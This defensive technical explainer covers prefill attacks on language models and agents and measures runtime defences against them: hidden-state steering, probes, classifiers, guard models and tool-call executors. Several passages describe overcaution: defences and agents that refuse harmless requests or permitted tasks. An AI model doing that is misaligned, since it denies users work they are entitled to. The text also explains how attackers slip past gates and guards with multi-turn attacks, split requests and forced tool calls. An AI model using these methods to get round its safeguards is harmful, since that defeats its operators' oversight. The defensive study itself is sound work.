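Recovery training puts the defence in a model's parameters, where later fine-tuning can remove it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can instead add a defence to the software that runs it, without changing the parameters. Several of these defences use the earlier finding that harm can still be detected from the model's hidden states even when a prefill weakens refusal. Some push the model back towards refusal, and others stop the output.

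### J-Anchor

Yang and colleagues designed J-Anchor to measure how a model reacts to a request and then keep the refusal signal from fading. It measures the reaction at the assistant's role marker, which comes before the first prefilled token, so the prefill can't affect the measurement.

J-Anchor uses the Jacobian lens to find several directions in the hidden states that correspond to refusal words, and one that corresponds to harm words. As before, a score of 0 is the harmless average and each point is one standard deviation. The defence has five steps:

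1. At the role marker, it records a reading rᵢ for each refusal direction i and a reading m for harmfulness.
2. A gate decides whether to act. It takes the larger of the main refusal reading and the harmfulness reading in each of three layers, and averages the results. If the average is 0.75 or less, the model answers normally.
3. If the gate opens, each refusal direction gets a target, Tᵢ = ρ · max(rᵢ, m), where ρ is 2 or 3 depending on the model. The target stays the same for the whole response.
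4. At each prefill token, it raises any refusal score that is below its target.
5. Once the model is writing freely, it raises a score only if that score has fallen below its original reading rᵢ.

The correction to a hidden state v is

v ← v + ‖v‖ · Σ σᵢ · max(Tᵢ − sᵢ, 0) · uᵢ

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, sᵢ is the current score, uᵢ is the refusal direction, and σᵢ converts points back into the units of the hidden state.

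Suppose that ρ is 3 and a request gives readings of 2 for one refusal direction and 3 for harmfulness, so the target is 9. If the score falls to 1 during the prefill, J-Anchor adds about 8 points. During free generation, J-Anchor corrects only scores below 2, so it leaves a score of 2.5 unchanged but raises a score of 1.5 toward 9. J-Anchor therefore pushes refusal well above its original reading. Some of that extra push may only correct for scale, because role markers and response tokens have separate harmless averages.

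Yang and colleagues tested a short prefill, the same for every request, and a deep prefill made of the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The judge read only the text the model added. These are the attack success rates on StrongREJECT, as shares of requests with one reply each:

| Model | Short prefill, no defence | Short prefill, J-Anchor | Deep prefill, no defence | Deep prefill, J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
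| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 0.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 11.5% |

On two other sets of requests, no rate with J-Anchor was above 5%. Yang and colleagues compared short and deep prefills against recovery training on two models. On one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, the short prefill succeeded on 0.3% of requests and the deep one on 60.1%.

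J-Anchor's side effects were small on most models. On two sets of harmless requests that sound harmful, it raised refusals by 0 to 5.3 percentage points. A second judge found a larger rise on Gemma 4, from 3.0% to 11.7% on one set. Accuracy on two sets of 100 maths problems stayed within three points of the original on all four models. The two Qwen models ran with reasoning mode off, so these results are weak evidence about models that reason before they answer.

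Without the gate, accuracy on the harder maths set fell from 87% to 43% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 55% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. Including the harmfulness reading in the target also matters, because some requests register as harmful without producing a strong refusal signal. When Yang and colleagues left it out, deep prefills succeeded on 31% to 44% of requests on Llama, up from at most 2.5%.

Kwon's experiment with adding back the harm direction also shows why it matters which tokens are corrected. Adding the direction only to response tokens made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests. Adding it to every token restored slightly more refusals of harmful requests (58% against 48%), but the model also refused 40% of harmless requests because it then represented them as harmful. J-Anchor changes only response tokens, and its gate keeps the correction off for most harmless requests.

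The gate is also the obvious target for an attacker, because it depends on the wording of the request. An API caller can't disable J-Anchor but can sometimes keep the gate from opening. Yang and colleagues combined the deep prefill with a multi-turn attack that adapted to the defended model's replies. The gate opened in 84 of 100 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful response. Of the 16 conversations in which it never opened, 13 ended in a harmful response.

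### Any-Depth Alignment

Any-Depth Alignment starts a new model turn partway through a response, much as vLLM does after closing a caller's unfinished message. It does this in a temporary copy of the conversation, so the user doesn't see the interruption.

At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the server copies the conversation so far and adds the assistant header, the group of markers that normally starts the model's turn. In the notation used earlier, the next token in the copy comes from

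P( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ, yₖ₊₁, …, yₜ, e, a)

where e ends the current message and a opens a new one. The model writes up to 20 tokens. If they contain a refusal, the server returns the refusal and ends the response. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original response continues.

A second version generates no extra text. The server adds the header, and a probe (a simple classifier) reads the model's hidden state there. If the probe labels the response harmful, the server stops it.

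*Any-Depth Alignment* compares both versions with other defences on Gemma-2-9B after prefills of 500 tokens. Each range covers four sets of harmful requests. The last column shows how often the check flagged replies to XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Defence | Refused or blocked | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 1.3% | No check |
| Recovery training | 47.0% to 61.3% | No check |
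| Fresh opening | 79.2% to 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe at the header | 99.7% to 100% | 0.4% |
| Asking the model if its last reply was harmful | 95.0% to 99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91.0% to 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate classifier | 95.6% to 99.6% | 8.6% |

The probe stayed close to 100% with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. The fresh opening depends on how well the model already refuses, so it worked less well on a distilled DeepSeek model. But it doesn't need access to hidden states, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% with 500-token prefills. Without it, the rate was below 25% even with 100-token prefills.

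The probe needs little computation because the server reuses its calculations for the earlier text. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the response is, and about as much computation as generating one more token. Checking every 100 tokens therefore adds about 1% to the computation needed for generation. The fresh opening can add up to 20%, because it may be 20 tokens long at each check. A separate classifier has to reread the whole text, which takes nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes at 10,000 tokens.

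False alarms are harder to pin down. Yang and colleagues tested both versions as rivals to J-Anchor and found many more refusals of harmless requests. The table shows their XSTest results for the two models where they used the probes released with the original paper:

| Model and judge | No defence | Fresh opening | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 7.6% | 40.8% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.8% | 11.6% | 6.8% |
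| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 4.0% | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.8% | 12.4% | 3.2% |

With the second judge, the probe causes almost no extra refusals. The fresh opening still causes some, but Yang and colleagues gave it a broader list of refusal keywords for harmless requests than for harmful ones, which probably made it stop more often. They also checked every 25 tokens, and frequent checks give more chances for a false alarm. If each check had a 1% false alarm rate, for example, ten independent checks would wrongly stop about 10% of harmless replies, and a hundred would stop about 63%. Operators should therefore measure false alarms per response, on replies as long as those their users receive.

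The probe survives fine-tuning much better than recovery training does. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut a recovery-trained model's refusal rate from 90% to 10% after a 100-token prefill. With the probe, the refusal rate was still above 99% after 1,000 steps. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the rate with the probe was about 90% for Gemma-2 and nearly 100% for Llama-2. The probe would suit a company that lets customers fine-tune a model but keeps it on its own servers. It doesn't help against people who run the model themselves, since they can remove it.

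### Where a classifier can look

Providers can also use a classifier to screen the model's input or output. What it catches depends on which parts of the conversation it reads.

A prefill cannot affect a classifier that reads only the request, and Kwon notes that ordinary input filters already have this advantage. Kwon's probe flagged every harmful request in the attacked set and no ordinary harmless ones, but this result only reflects the probe's normal accuracy, which was much lower on the other collection mentioned earlier. A request-only classifier also misses cases where the harmful subject appears only in the prefill.

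Reading the prefill as well closes that gap, but an ordinary content filter may still miss the attack, because a short prefill can be harmless on its own and a problem only as the answer to a harmful request. In later work covering fourteen models, Li and colleagues found that content filters gave limited protection and that detectors that examine how the prefill relates to the prompt did better.

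An earlier experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why that relationship matters. When they prefilled DeepSeek V3's response with a fixed agreement to help, the attack succeeded on 57.1% of requests, compared with 4.4% for an unrelated opening. Attackers therefore benefit from a prefill that fits the request, but that fit also makes the prefill easier to detect. Legitimate prefills fit their requests too, so the detector has to check whether the prefill accepts a request that the model should refuse.

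The high scores of Llama Guard and Granite Guardian in the table above are consistent with this finding. Those classifiers read the request together with 500 tokens of explicit harmful instructions, which are much easier to recognise than a short agreement. A defender should test both lengths.

A classifier can also read the output as the model writes it and catch harm that appears in neither the request nor the prefill, but some of the answer may reach the user before the classifier stops it. When Li and colleagues attacked Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with prefills, the replies often stopped after a few words, and the researchers suspected that an outside detector had cut them off. Their optimised prefills succeeded on 12% to 23% of requests to these models, compared with at least 85% for the other four models they tested.

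### What Anthropic says about its classifiers

Anthropic first used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attackers could hide harm by splitting it between the input and the output. For example, an answer about food flavourings looks harmless unless it is read with the request, which used "food flavorings" as code for chemical reagents. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the output in the context of the input. Comparing a prefill with its prompt applies the same principle.

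*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a two-stage system in which classifiers that use little compute screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. It also combines probes on the model's hidden states with classifiers outside the model. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and that the final decision is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the outside classifier.

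The system uses a fortieth as much compute as Anthropic's basic exchange classifier. If the probe uses almost none, sending only 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage would cut compute about 18-fold, so the rest of the saving presumably comes from a second stage that uses less compute per exchange.

The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. This rate isn't comparable with the XSTest rates above, because XSTest consists entirely of requests chosen to sound harmful. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no single attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those from an unprotected model. This is good evidence that the system resists universal attacks, but an attack could get detailed answers to several of the questions and still count as a failure. The result also doesn't separate prefills from other attacks, so it doesn't show how much the classifiers help against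 them.

### Whether models notice text they didn't write

A model might also protect itself by recognising that someone else wrote part of its turn. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute. They used harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games, so that it wouldn't object to the inserted text merely because the text was harmful. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings of the question.

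They then inserted text in one of three places: the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or an earlier turn. They recorded resistance if the model's final answer moved away from the position in the inserted text, and detection if the model, when asked afterwards, said that it hadn't written all of its earlier text.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of insertions that went against its preferences, depending on their position, and never flagged its own text as inserted. Across all eight models, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. When the insertion was at the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 detected it but still followed it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it resisted the insertion without detecting it.

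Noticing an insertion and resisting it seem to depend on different cues. When Wang and colleagues had another model rephrase inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but were hardly more likely to resist it. Resistance depended more on whether the inserted text disagreed with the model's usual preference. A model could therefore recognise, when asked, that a prefill sounds unlike its own writing, without this affecting what it writes next.

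Asking a model whether a conversation was altered also prompts it to check. In a separate test of 14 models on altered conversations, the models almost never mentioned the alteration when simply asked to continue, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Warning models in advance made them detect and resist more alterations, but also disown more of their own text.

A model also shouldn't refuse every time it notices an insertion, since honest developers insert text too. Treating the inserted text as the caller's claim and judging the request again would be more useful. The preference tests don't measure whether models do this with harmful requests, because none of the questions called for a refusal.

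Models were unreliable at recognizing their own work in long, tool-heavy records of coding agents. Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own coding records from those of other models, but was close to chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Opus 4.6 classified nearly every coding record as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had produced. Some models were more likely to identify work as their own if it had succeeded, and hidden formatting tags revealed that some of the text came from elsewhere. A deployed agent would have different cues, so a developer can't count on the same results.

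### Harm in the arguments of a tool call

The table shows who can switch each defence off and what its tests say about tool calls.

| Defence | Who can switch it off | Evidence on tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| J-Anchor | Whoever runs the model | None. The tests cover chat replies and maths. |
| Any-Depth Alignment | Whoever runs the model | None. The paper suggests a check before each action as future work. |
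| Classifier on the request or prefill | Whoever runs the classifier | None from Kwon or Li and colleagues, whose attacks sought harmful text. |
| Anthropic's exchange classifiers | Anthropic | The headline results are for answers to questions. |
| Noticing inserted text | No setting controls it, but fine-tuning might remove it | Coding records with many tool calls, scored on who wrote them and not on refusal. |

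Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and an attacker who can write in the assistant's turn writes the start of a deletion call, including the path to the company's only backup. The request is harmless, so a request classifier should pass it. J-Anchor's gate also reads the request, so it would probably stay shut and leave the model undefended.

Any-Depth Alignment can use the path to detect harm, but it may check too late. The backup call in the earlier example has 23 tokens, so a server that checks every 25 tokens could miss it. The server would need to check each completed call before passing it to the executor. The probe would also need testing on tool calls, because it was trained on ordinary conversation. Rodríguez and colleagues' results suggest that some of the signal would carry over, since their conversational readout could partly separate harmful from harmless tool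 requests.

Constrained decoding causes another problem for defences that work by producing a refusal. J-Anchor pushes the model towards words such as "sorry", but a grammar may block those words. The push might then change the model's choice among the permitted words unpredictably, or have no useful effect. Any-Depth Alignment can avoid this if the server lifts the grammar in the temporary copy, where the model needs to write freely. Its probe version doesn't generate text, so the grammar doesn't affect it.

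Reading the path may still not be enough, because the harm also depends on whether the company has other copies, and the attacker can invent a tool result that lists some. Software that checks the finished call against the actual file system can tell whether those copies exist, but a classifier that reads only the conversation can't.

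## Checking a tool call before it runs

After the model finishes writing the backup call, the executor can inspect the whole call and block it. This check doesn't depend on who chose the first tokens, because the deletion does the same damage whether the model or an attacker wrote the path.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a theorem about checking actions before they run. Suppose a function takes a proposed action, its arguments and some context, such as the user's identity, and returns allow or deny. If the function is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that it denies. A prefill only changes which sequence the model produces, so the theorem still applies when an attacker writes the start of the output. The theorem nearly restates its own assumptions,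 so it is mainly useful as a list of what a builder has to get right. It doesn't limit what the model attempts, and the model may keep making forbidden calls. Cartagena and Teixeira found that their blocking software reduced leaks but not attempts.

The context used to check a tool call needs as much protection as the call itself. The executor should get the user's identity from the login session and the state of the files from the file system, not from a conversation that an attacker may have edited.

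### The backup call, check by check

Suppose an application forwards a prefill containing the first 18 tokens of the backup call, and the model completes it. The application's developer owns the executor.

The executor first validates the call against the tool's schema. This catches broken JSON, a missing path or a tool that doesn't exist, but the backup call passes. The executor should use its own copy of the schema, not one that arrived with the request. *ToolFence* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls, shows the agent one list of tools, which may include third-party descriptions, and checks calls against a separate, reviewed list.

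The next check is whether this user may delete these files. *Trident* (2026) uses two policies. An administrator writes a root policy before deployment, and a language model writes a narrower policy for each task based on the user's request. In one example, the root policy lets an office agent pay at most $5,000 to a vendor on file. Approval can let a call exceed the task policy but not the root policy. If the user is the attacker and asks to delete the backup, the task policy may well permit it, so the root policy has to prohibit it. Neither policy stops someone the administrator has authorised to delete backups.

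The executor then checks the arguments. A simple rule could limit deletions to three temporary folders. *ToolFence* is stricter with sensitive arguments, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. Each must either match a value fixed in advance or come from a specified field in the result of a specified tool call. The executor should look for that result in its own log, because an attacker may have invented the one in the conversation. The source of a value matters because, as *ActGov* (2026) explains, the same argument may be harmless if the user supplied it and malicious if it came from an untrusted email.

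A check that only compares the text of a path can also give the wrong result, since a file name in a temporary folder may be a link to the backup. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that identifies the actual object before it authorises the call, then checks that the operation reaches that object. But argument limits only cover the cases someone thought of, so a rule about `delete_file` won't stop another tool from overwriting the backup with an empty file.

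A guard model, a separate language model that checks proposed calls, might flag one that would destroy a backup by overwriting it, but it might also wrongly classify the call as one the user consented to. If the guard's verdict is uncertain, the executor can pause and ask a person. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends showing the reviewer the exact action with only the context needed to judge it, and blocking the action if the review times out. If the user is the attacker, someone else has to review the call, because the user would approve it.

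Finally, a sandbox limits what the running program can reach. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that blocks writes to a folder. The rule covers Claude's file tools and some shell commands, but a script that Claude runs can still open files there itself. The operating system can block the script too. If the agent's process has no write access to the backup folder, the deletion fails even if the call passed every earlier check.

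| Check | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | The form of the call | A harmful call in the right form |
| Identity and permission | The user, the tool and the resource | Misuse by someone with permission |
| Argument limits | Exact values and, in some systems, their origin | Another route to the same damage |
| Guard model | The call and part of the conversation | Harm it misjudges, or consent it imagines |
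| Human approval | Whatever the application shows the reviewer | Harm the reviewer doesn't notice |
| Sandbox | Access to files, networks and processes | Harm through access the task needs, such as sending email |

### The order of the checks and gaps between them

A tool-call check should apply firm prohibitions before permissions, so that a broad permission can't override them. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents, returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny" for each call and applies its hard safety denials before ordinary rules.

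Anthropic documents a longer sequence for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A call goes through the developer's own check (a hook), deny rules, rules that require confirmation, the general permission mode, allow rules and finally a function that can ask a person. A deny rule can still block a call that the hook approved. But an allow rule can approve a call before it reaches the final function, so a safety check placed there may never run. Anthropic advises putting checks for such calls in the hook, which runs even for automatically approved calls.

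Some tools run without a check. In OpenAI's *Guardrails*, checks on tool calls cover functions that the developer defines, but not OpenAI's hosted tools or its built-in tools for the shell, the computer and file patches. A separate check on the user's input runs alongside the model by default, so the agent may use a tool before that check finds a problem. Developers can set this check to finish before the model starts, and OpenAI recommends putting validation next to any tool that has side effects.

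### Fixed rules and guard models

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time and takes very little compute. *NOMOS* (2026) compares its fixed checks, which took microseconds and needed no extra model calls, with a reimplementation of a system in which a language model reads the whole dialogue before every call that changes something. The model-based check increased average running time by 74% and needed 347 extra model calls across 250 simulated airline tasks.

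Rules take work to write, so some systems have a model write them. *Sapien* (2026) generates a policy once per task from the user's prompt and the tool documentation, and enforces it on every call. The policy limits an agent that strays from the task. It offers less protection against a malicious user because, as with *Trident*'s task policy, the attacker writes the prompt used to generate the policy.

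Guard models can handle situations that no rule covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. Read-only tools and edits inside the project skip the guard, which checks other calls in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about anything the first flagged. Fixed rules that deny a call or require confirmation run before the guard, so the guard can't overrule them.

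The guard reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent couldn't talk the guard into a bad decision, and removed the tool results to keep out injected instructions. The same design should help when an attacker writes text in the model's name. The guard would not see a prefilled sentence claiming that the user had approved a deletion, or an invented tool result showing a second backup. It would still see invented tool calls from earlier turns and anything the attacker wrote as the user.

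On 10,000 ordinary tool calls, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%, compared with 8.5% for the first stage alone. But adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions from real sessions, so the true rate is quite uncertain. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the full system missed 5.7%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. It could easily make the same mistake with the backup if the user had asked the agent to free up disk space.

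In a study that Anthropic ran, human reviewers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the guard did. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the guard stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

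The testers caught only six commands that the guard allowed. If a person and the guard had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the guard alone. Asking people about a few important decisions probably makes more sense. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems, which would surely include deleting a company's only backup.

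### Returning a flagged call to the agent

Blocking a call can also stop legitimate work. In June 2026, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, introduced TRIAD, which gives an agent a chance to correct its plan. Before each call, a guard model called Tri-Guard reads the task, the history, the available tools, the agent's stated plan and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis and chooses one of three decisions:

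- Proceed runs the call.
- Update returns the analysis to the agent, which writes a new plan and call for the guard to check.
- Refuse tells the agent to explain in plain text why it can't comply, and ends the task.

TRIAD allows three attempts at a revision. If the guard still hasn't approved the call, the task ends without running it.

Tri-Guard is a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that Sun and colleagues trained on agents' past tasks, with analyses written by GPT-5.4. In tests with four agents, TRIAD cut the average success rate of prompt injection attacks from 74.5% to 10.4%, and raised the share of test cases in which the agent finished the user's original task from 28.5% to 68.6%. With an untrained version of the guard, only about 5.5% of attacks succeeded, but the agents finished only about 26% of the original tasks.

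Tests where the user asks for something harmful are closer to the attacks considered here. These are the results on AgentHarm, where both scores give partial credit:

| Agent | Harm score, no guard | Harm score, TRIAD | Harmless-task score, no guard | Harmless-task score, TRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 77.0% | 9.9% | 86.3% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.9% | 13.3% | 91.1% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.7% | 15.4% | 86.1% | 77.4% |
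| GPT-5.1 | 21.7% | 13.7% | 82.4% | 74.1% |

TRIAD helped most with agents that seldom refused on their own. Every agent did less useful work, largely because refusal rates on harmless tasks rose from 0–4% to 12.5–19.3%. For GPT-5.1, the losses slightly outweighed the gains, and the study's combined score for helpfulness and safety fell from 80.3 to 79.7.

TRIAD also slows the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, the average time per step rose from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, so a 20-step task would take about 100 seconds longer. The largest delay added to a single step was 24 seconds.

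### Rewriting the agent's next thought

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) intervenes slightly earlier, at the short thought many agents write before each action to say what they plan to do and why. A plug-in model rewrites that thought if it leads towards harm or towards refusing a permitted task. The agent, which is not itself modified, then writes its action from the corrected thought.

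The plug-in was tested on 1,000 groups of four tasks. The tasks in each group share a workflow but differ in how risky they sound and whether the agent has permission. In one group, a request to "inject" a "fabricated" invoice for $50,000 is harmless because the invoice stays in a test environment. Another request presents an "adjusted" invoice as preparation for an audit, but carrying it out would falsify the company's real accounts. An agent that reacts only to alarming words would refuse the first request and carry out the second.

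GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. With the plug-in, it completed 57.8% of the permitted tasks and was just as safe on the forbidden ones. Across ten combinations of model and agent software, completion of the permitted tasks rose by 18.2 percentage points on average, and safety on the forbidden tasks rose by 5.4 points.

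These averages obscure a drop in GPT-5.5's safety across all four kinds of task, from 99.4% to 95.5%. Its score on the disguised harmful tasks didn't change, so the drop came from the other three kinds. Training the plug-in also matters, because an untrained one cut GPT-5.5's safety on disguised harmful tasks to 87.6%. GuardAgent, which writes code to block unsafe calls, raised safety on those tasks to 99.9%, but completion of permitted tasks that look risky fell to 18.2%.

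The plug-in is a 14-billion-parameter model that runs before most actions. If it changes a thought, the agent also has to write its action again.

### Neither system was tested with a forced opening

Both studies put the harm in the user's request or, for TRIAD, sometimes in a tool result. Neither tested attacks in which the attacker writes the start of a response or tool call, so any conclusion about those attacks has to be inferred from the designs.

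TRIAD should keep some of its protection, because its guard reads the actual call and can refuse it. But the guard also reads the agent's plan, which could contain a false justification if an attacker wrote it. Anthropic's guard would never see that justification.

AgentBoundary's plug-in looks more vulnerable. It doesn't receive the arguments of the next action, so it can't detect the backup's path there. It also needs a written thought to correct, and the agent can't write one before a forced tool call on Anthropic's API. Even if the agent writes a thought, correcting it may not help much when the attacker's 18 tokens still start the next call.

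### When a blocked call goes back to a forced model

Many systems return a blocked call to the model so it can try something safer. *Sapien* does this, and so does OpenAI's guardrails library by default. This is sensible when the agent made an honest mistake, but it can fail badly if the application keeps forcing tool calls.

Suppose an application sets tool choice to `required` on every request, and the executor blocks a deletion and returns an explanation. The model may now be ready to refuse, but the next request again requires a tool call. Without a `decline` tool, the model has to call something else or try the deletion again. If the application also resends the prefill, the model may be able to choose little more than the end of the path.

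A developer describes a similar loop in an OpenAI forum thread, *Infinite loop with "tool_choice": "required" or type*. When the application forced a tool call, the model kept returning the same calls after receiving their results, but it answered normally with `auto`. Although the calls in the thread were successful, the application's settings would cause the same problem with blocked calls.

Repeated attempts also give a guard model more chances to make a mistake. If it misses 17% of dangerous calls and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 43% for three attempts (1 − 0.83³) and 98% for twenty. These figures are probably too high, because real errors are unlikely to be independent, especially if the agent repeats the same call. A fixed rule that blocks a call will block it every time, though the agent may eventually find a call that the rule doesn't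 cover.

The executor therefore has to be able to end the task whatever the model outputs. TRIAD already limits the agent this way after a refusal. The agent is supposed to reply in plain text, and if a setting forces it to write another call, TRIAD doesn't run it. OpenAI's library has a setting that stops the run after a violation. Anthropic's guard returns blocked calls to Claude, but after three denials in a row or twenty in a session, it hands the decision to a person, or ends the process if nobody is available.

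To let the model explain itself, an application can send one more request with tool choice set to `none` and no prefill. It can also show the user a prewritten refusal, which doesn't depend on the model.

### Attackers who own the executor

These checks protect an application from its users, but they don't protect a model provider from API customers who run their own tools. Those customers, like people who run open-weight models, control the code that executes tool calls, so they can remove the schema check, the guard and the sandbox.

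A check in the executor comes too late for some calls, even if nobody removes it. When the harmful text is the argument, as in Wu and colleagues' attack, an attacker can copy the text without running the call.

The provider therefore has to screen a tool call's arguments before returning them. Classifiers that monitor generation could do this if they covered tool calls as well as prose.

Applications can leak harmful arguments too. If the executor blocks a fraudulent email but the error message includes it, the user still gets the text. The application should return a short, generic refusal and keep the blocked arguments in a log that the user can't open.

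### What application builders can do

The safest approach is to build each model request on the server and take only one thing from the user, the text of the new message. A simplified version looks like this:

```
text = read_user_text(request)      # ignore roles and model settings
history = load_history(session)     # stored on the server

reply = ask_model(history + user_message(text),
                  tools=OUR_TOOLS, tool_choice="auto")

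for call in reply.tool_calls:
    if check(call, session.user) != "allow":
        end_task("This action isn't permitted.")
for call in reply.tool_calls:
    run(call)
```

The server labels the user's text as a user message, so a user can't submit an assistant message for the model to continue. It should also discard unexpected fields, such as `prefix`, `partial` and `name`. If the application needs to continue an answer that hit its length limit, it can use the copy in its own records.

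When the server stores the conversation history, it has to check that each conversation belongs to the logged-in user, or one user could load another's history. Storing the history this way doesn't remove prompt injections from content the agent fetches, because the server stores that content too.

Tool choice, the tool list and the schemas should stay in the developer's code. A user who can edit any of these may be able to force a particular tool, remove the `decline` option or limit an argument to one harmful value. A feature that needs a forced call should offer only its own tools, and the code should switch off forcing after a denial.

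The loop checks every call before it runs any of them. Otherwise, if a response contains two calls, the first could finish before the check rejects the second. In a longer task, the executor should check each call again just before running it, since an earlier call may have changed the files. If a check crashes or times out, the executor should treat the call as denied.

Builders can test much of this without attacking a model. They can submit an assistant message from the browser and confirm that the server discards it. In a test environment, they can also send a complete deletion call straight to the executor, once for a temporary file and once for a dummy backup. The executor should delete the temporary file but refuse to delete the backup. Changing the model's name, the prompt or the supposed author of the call shouldn't affect either result.
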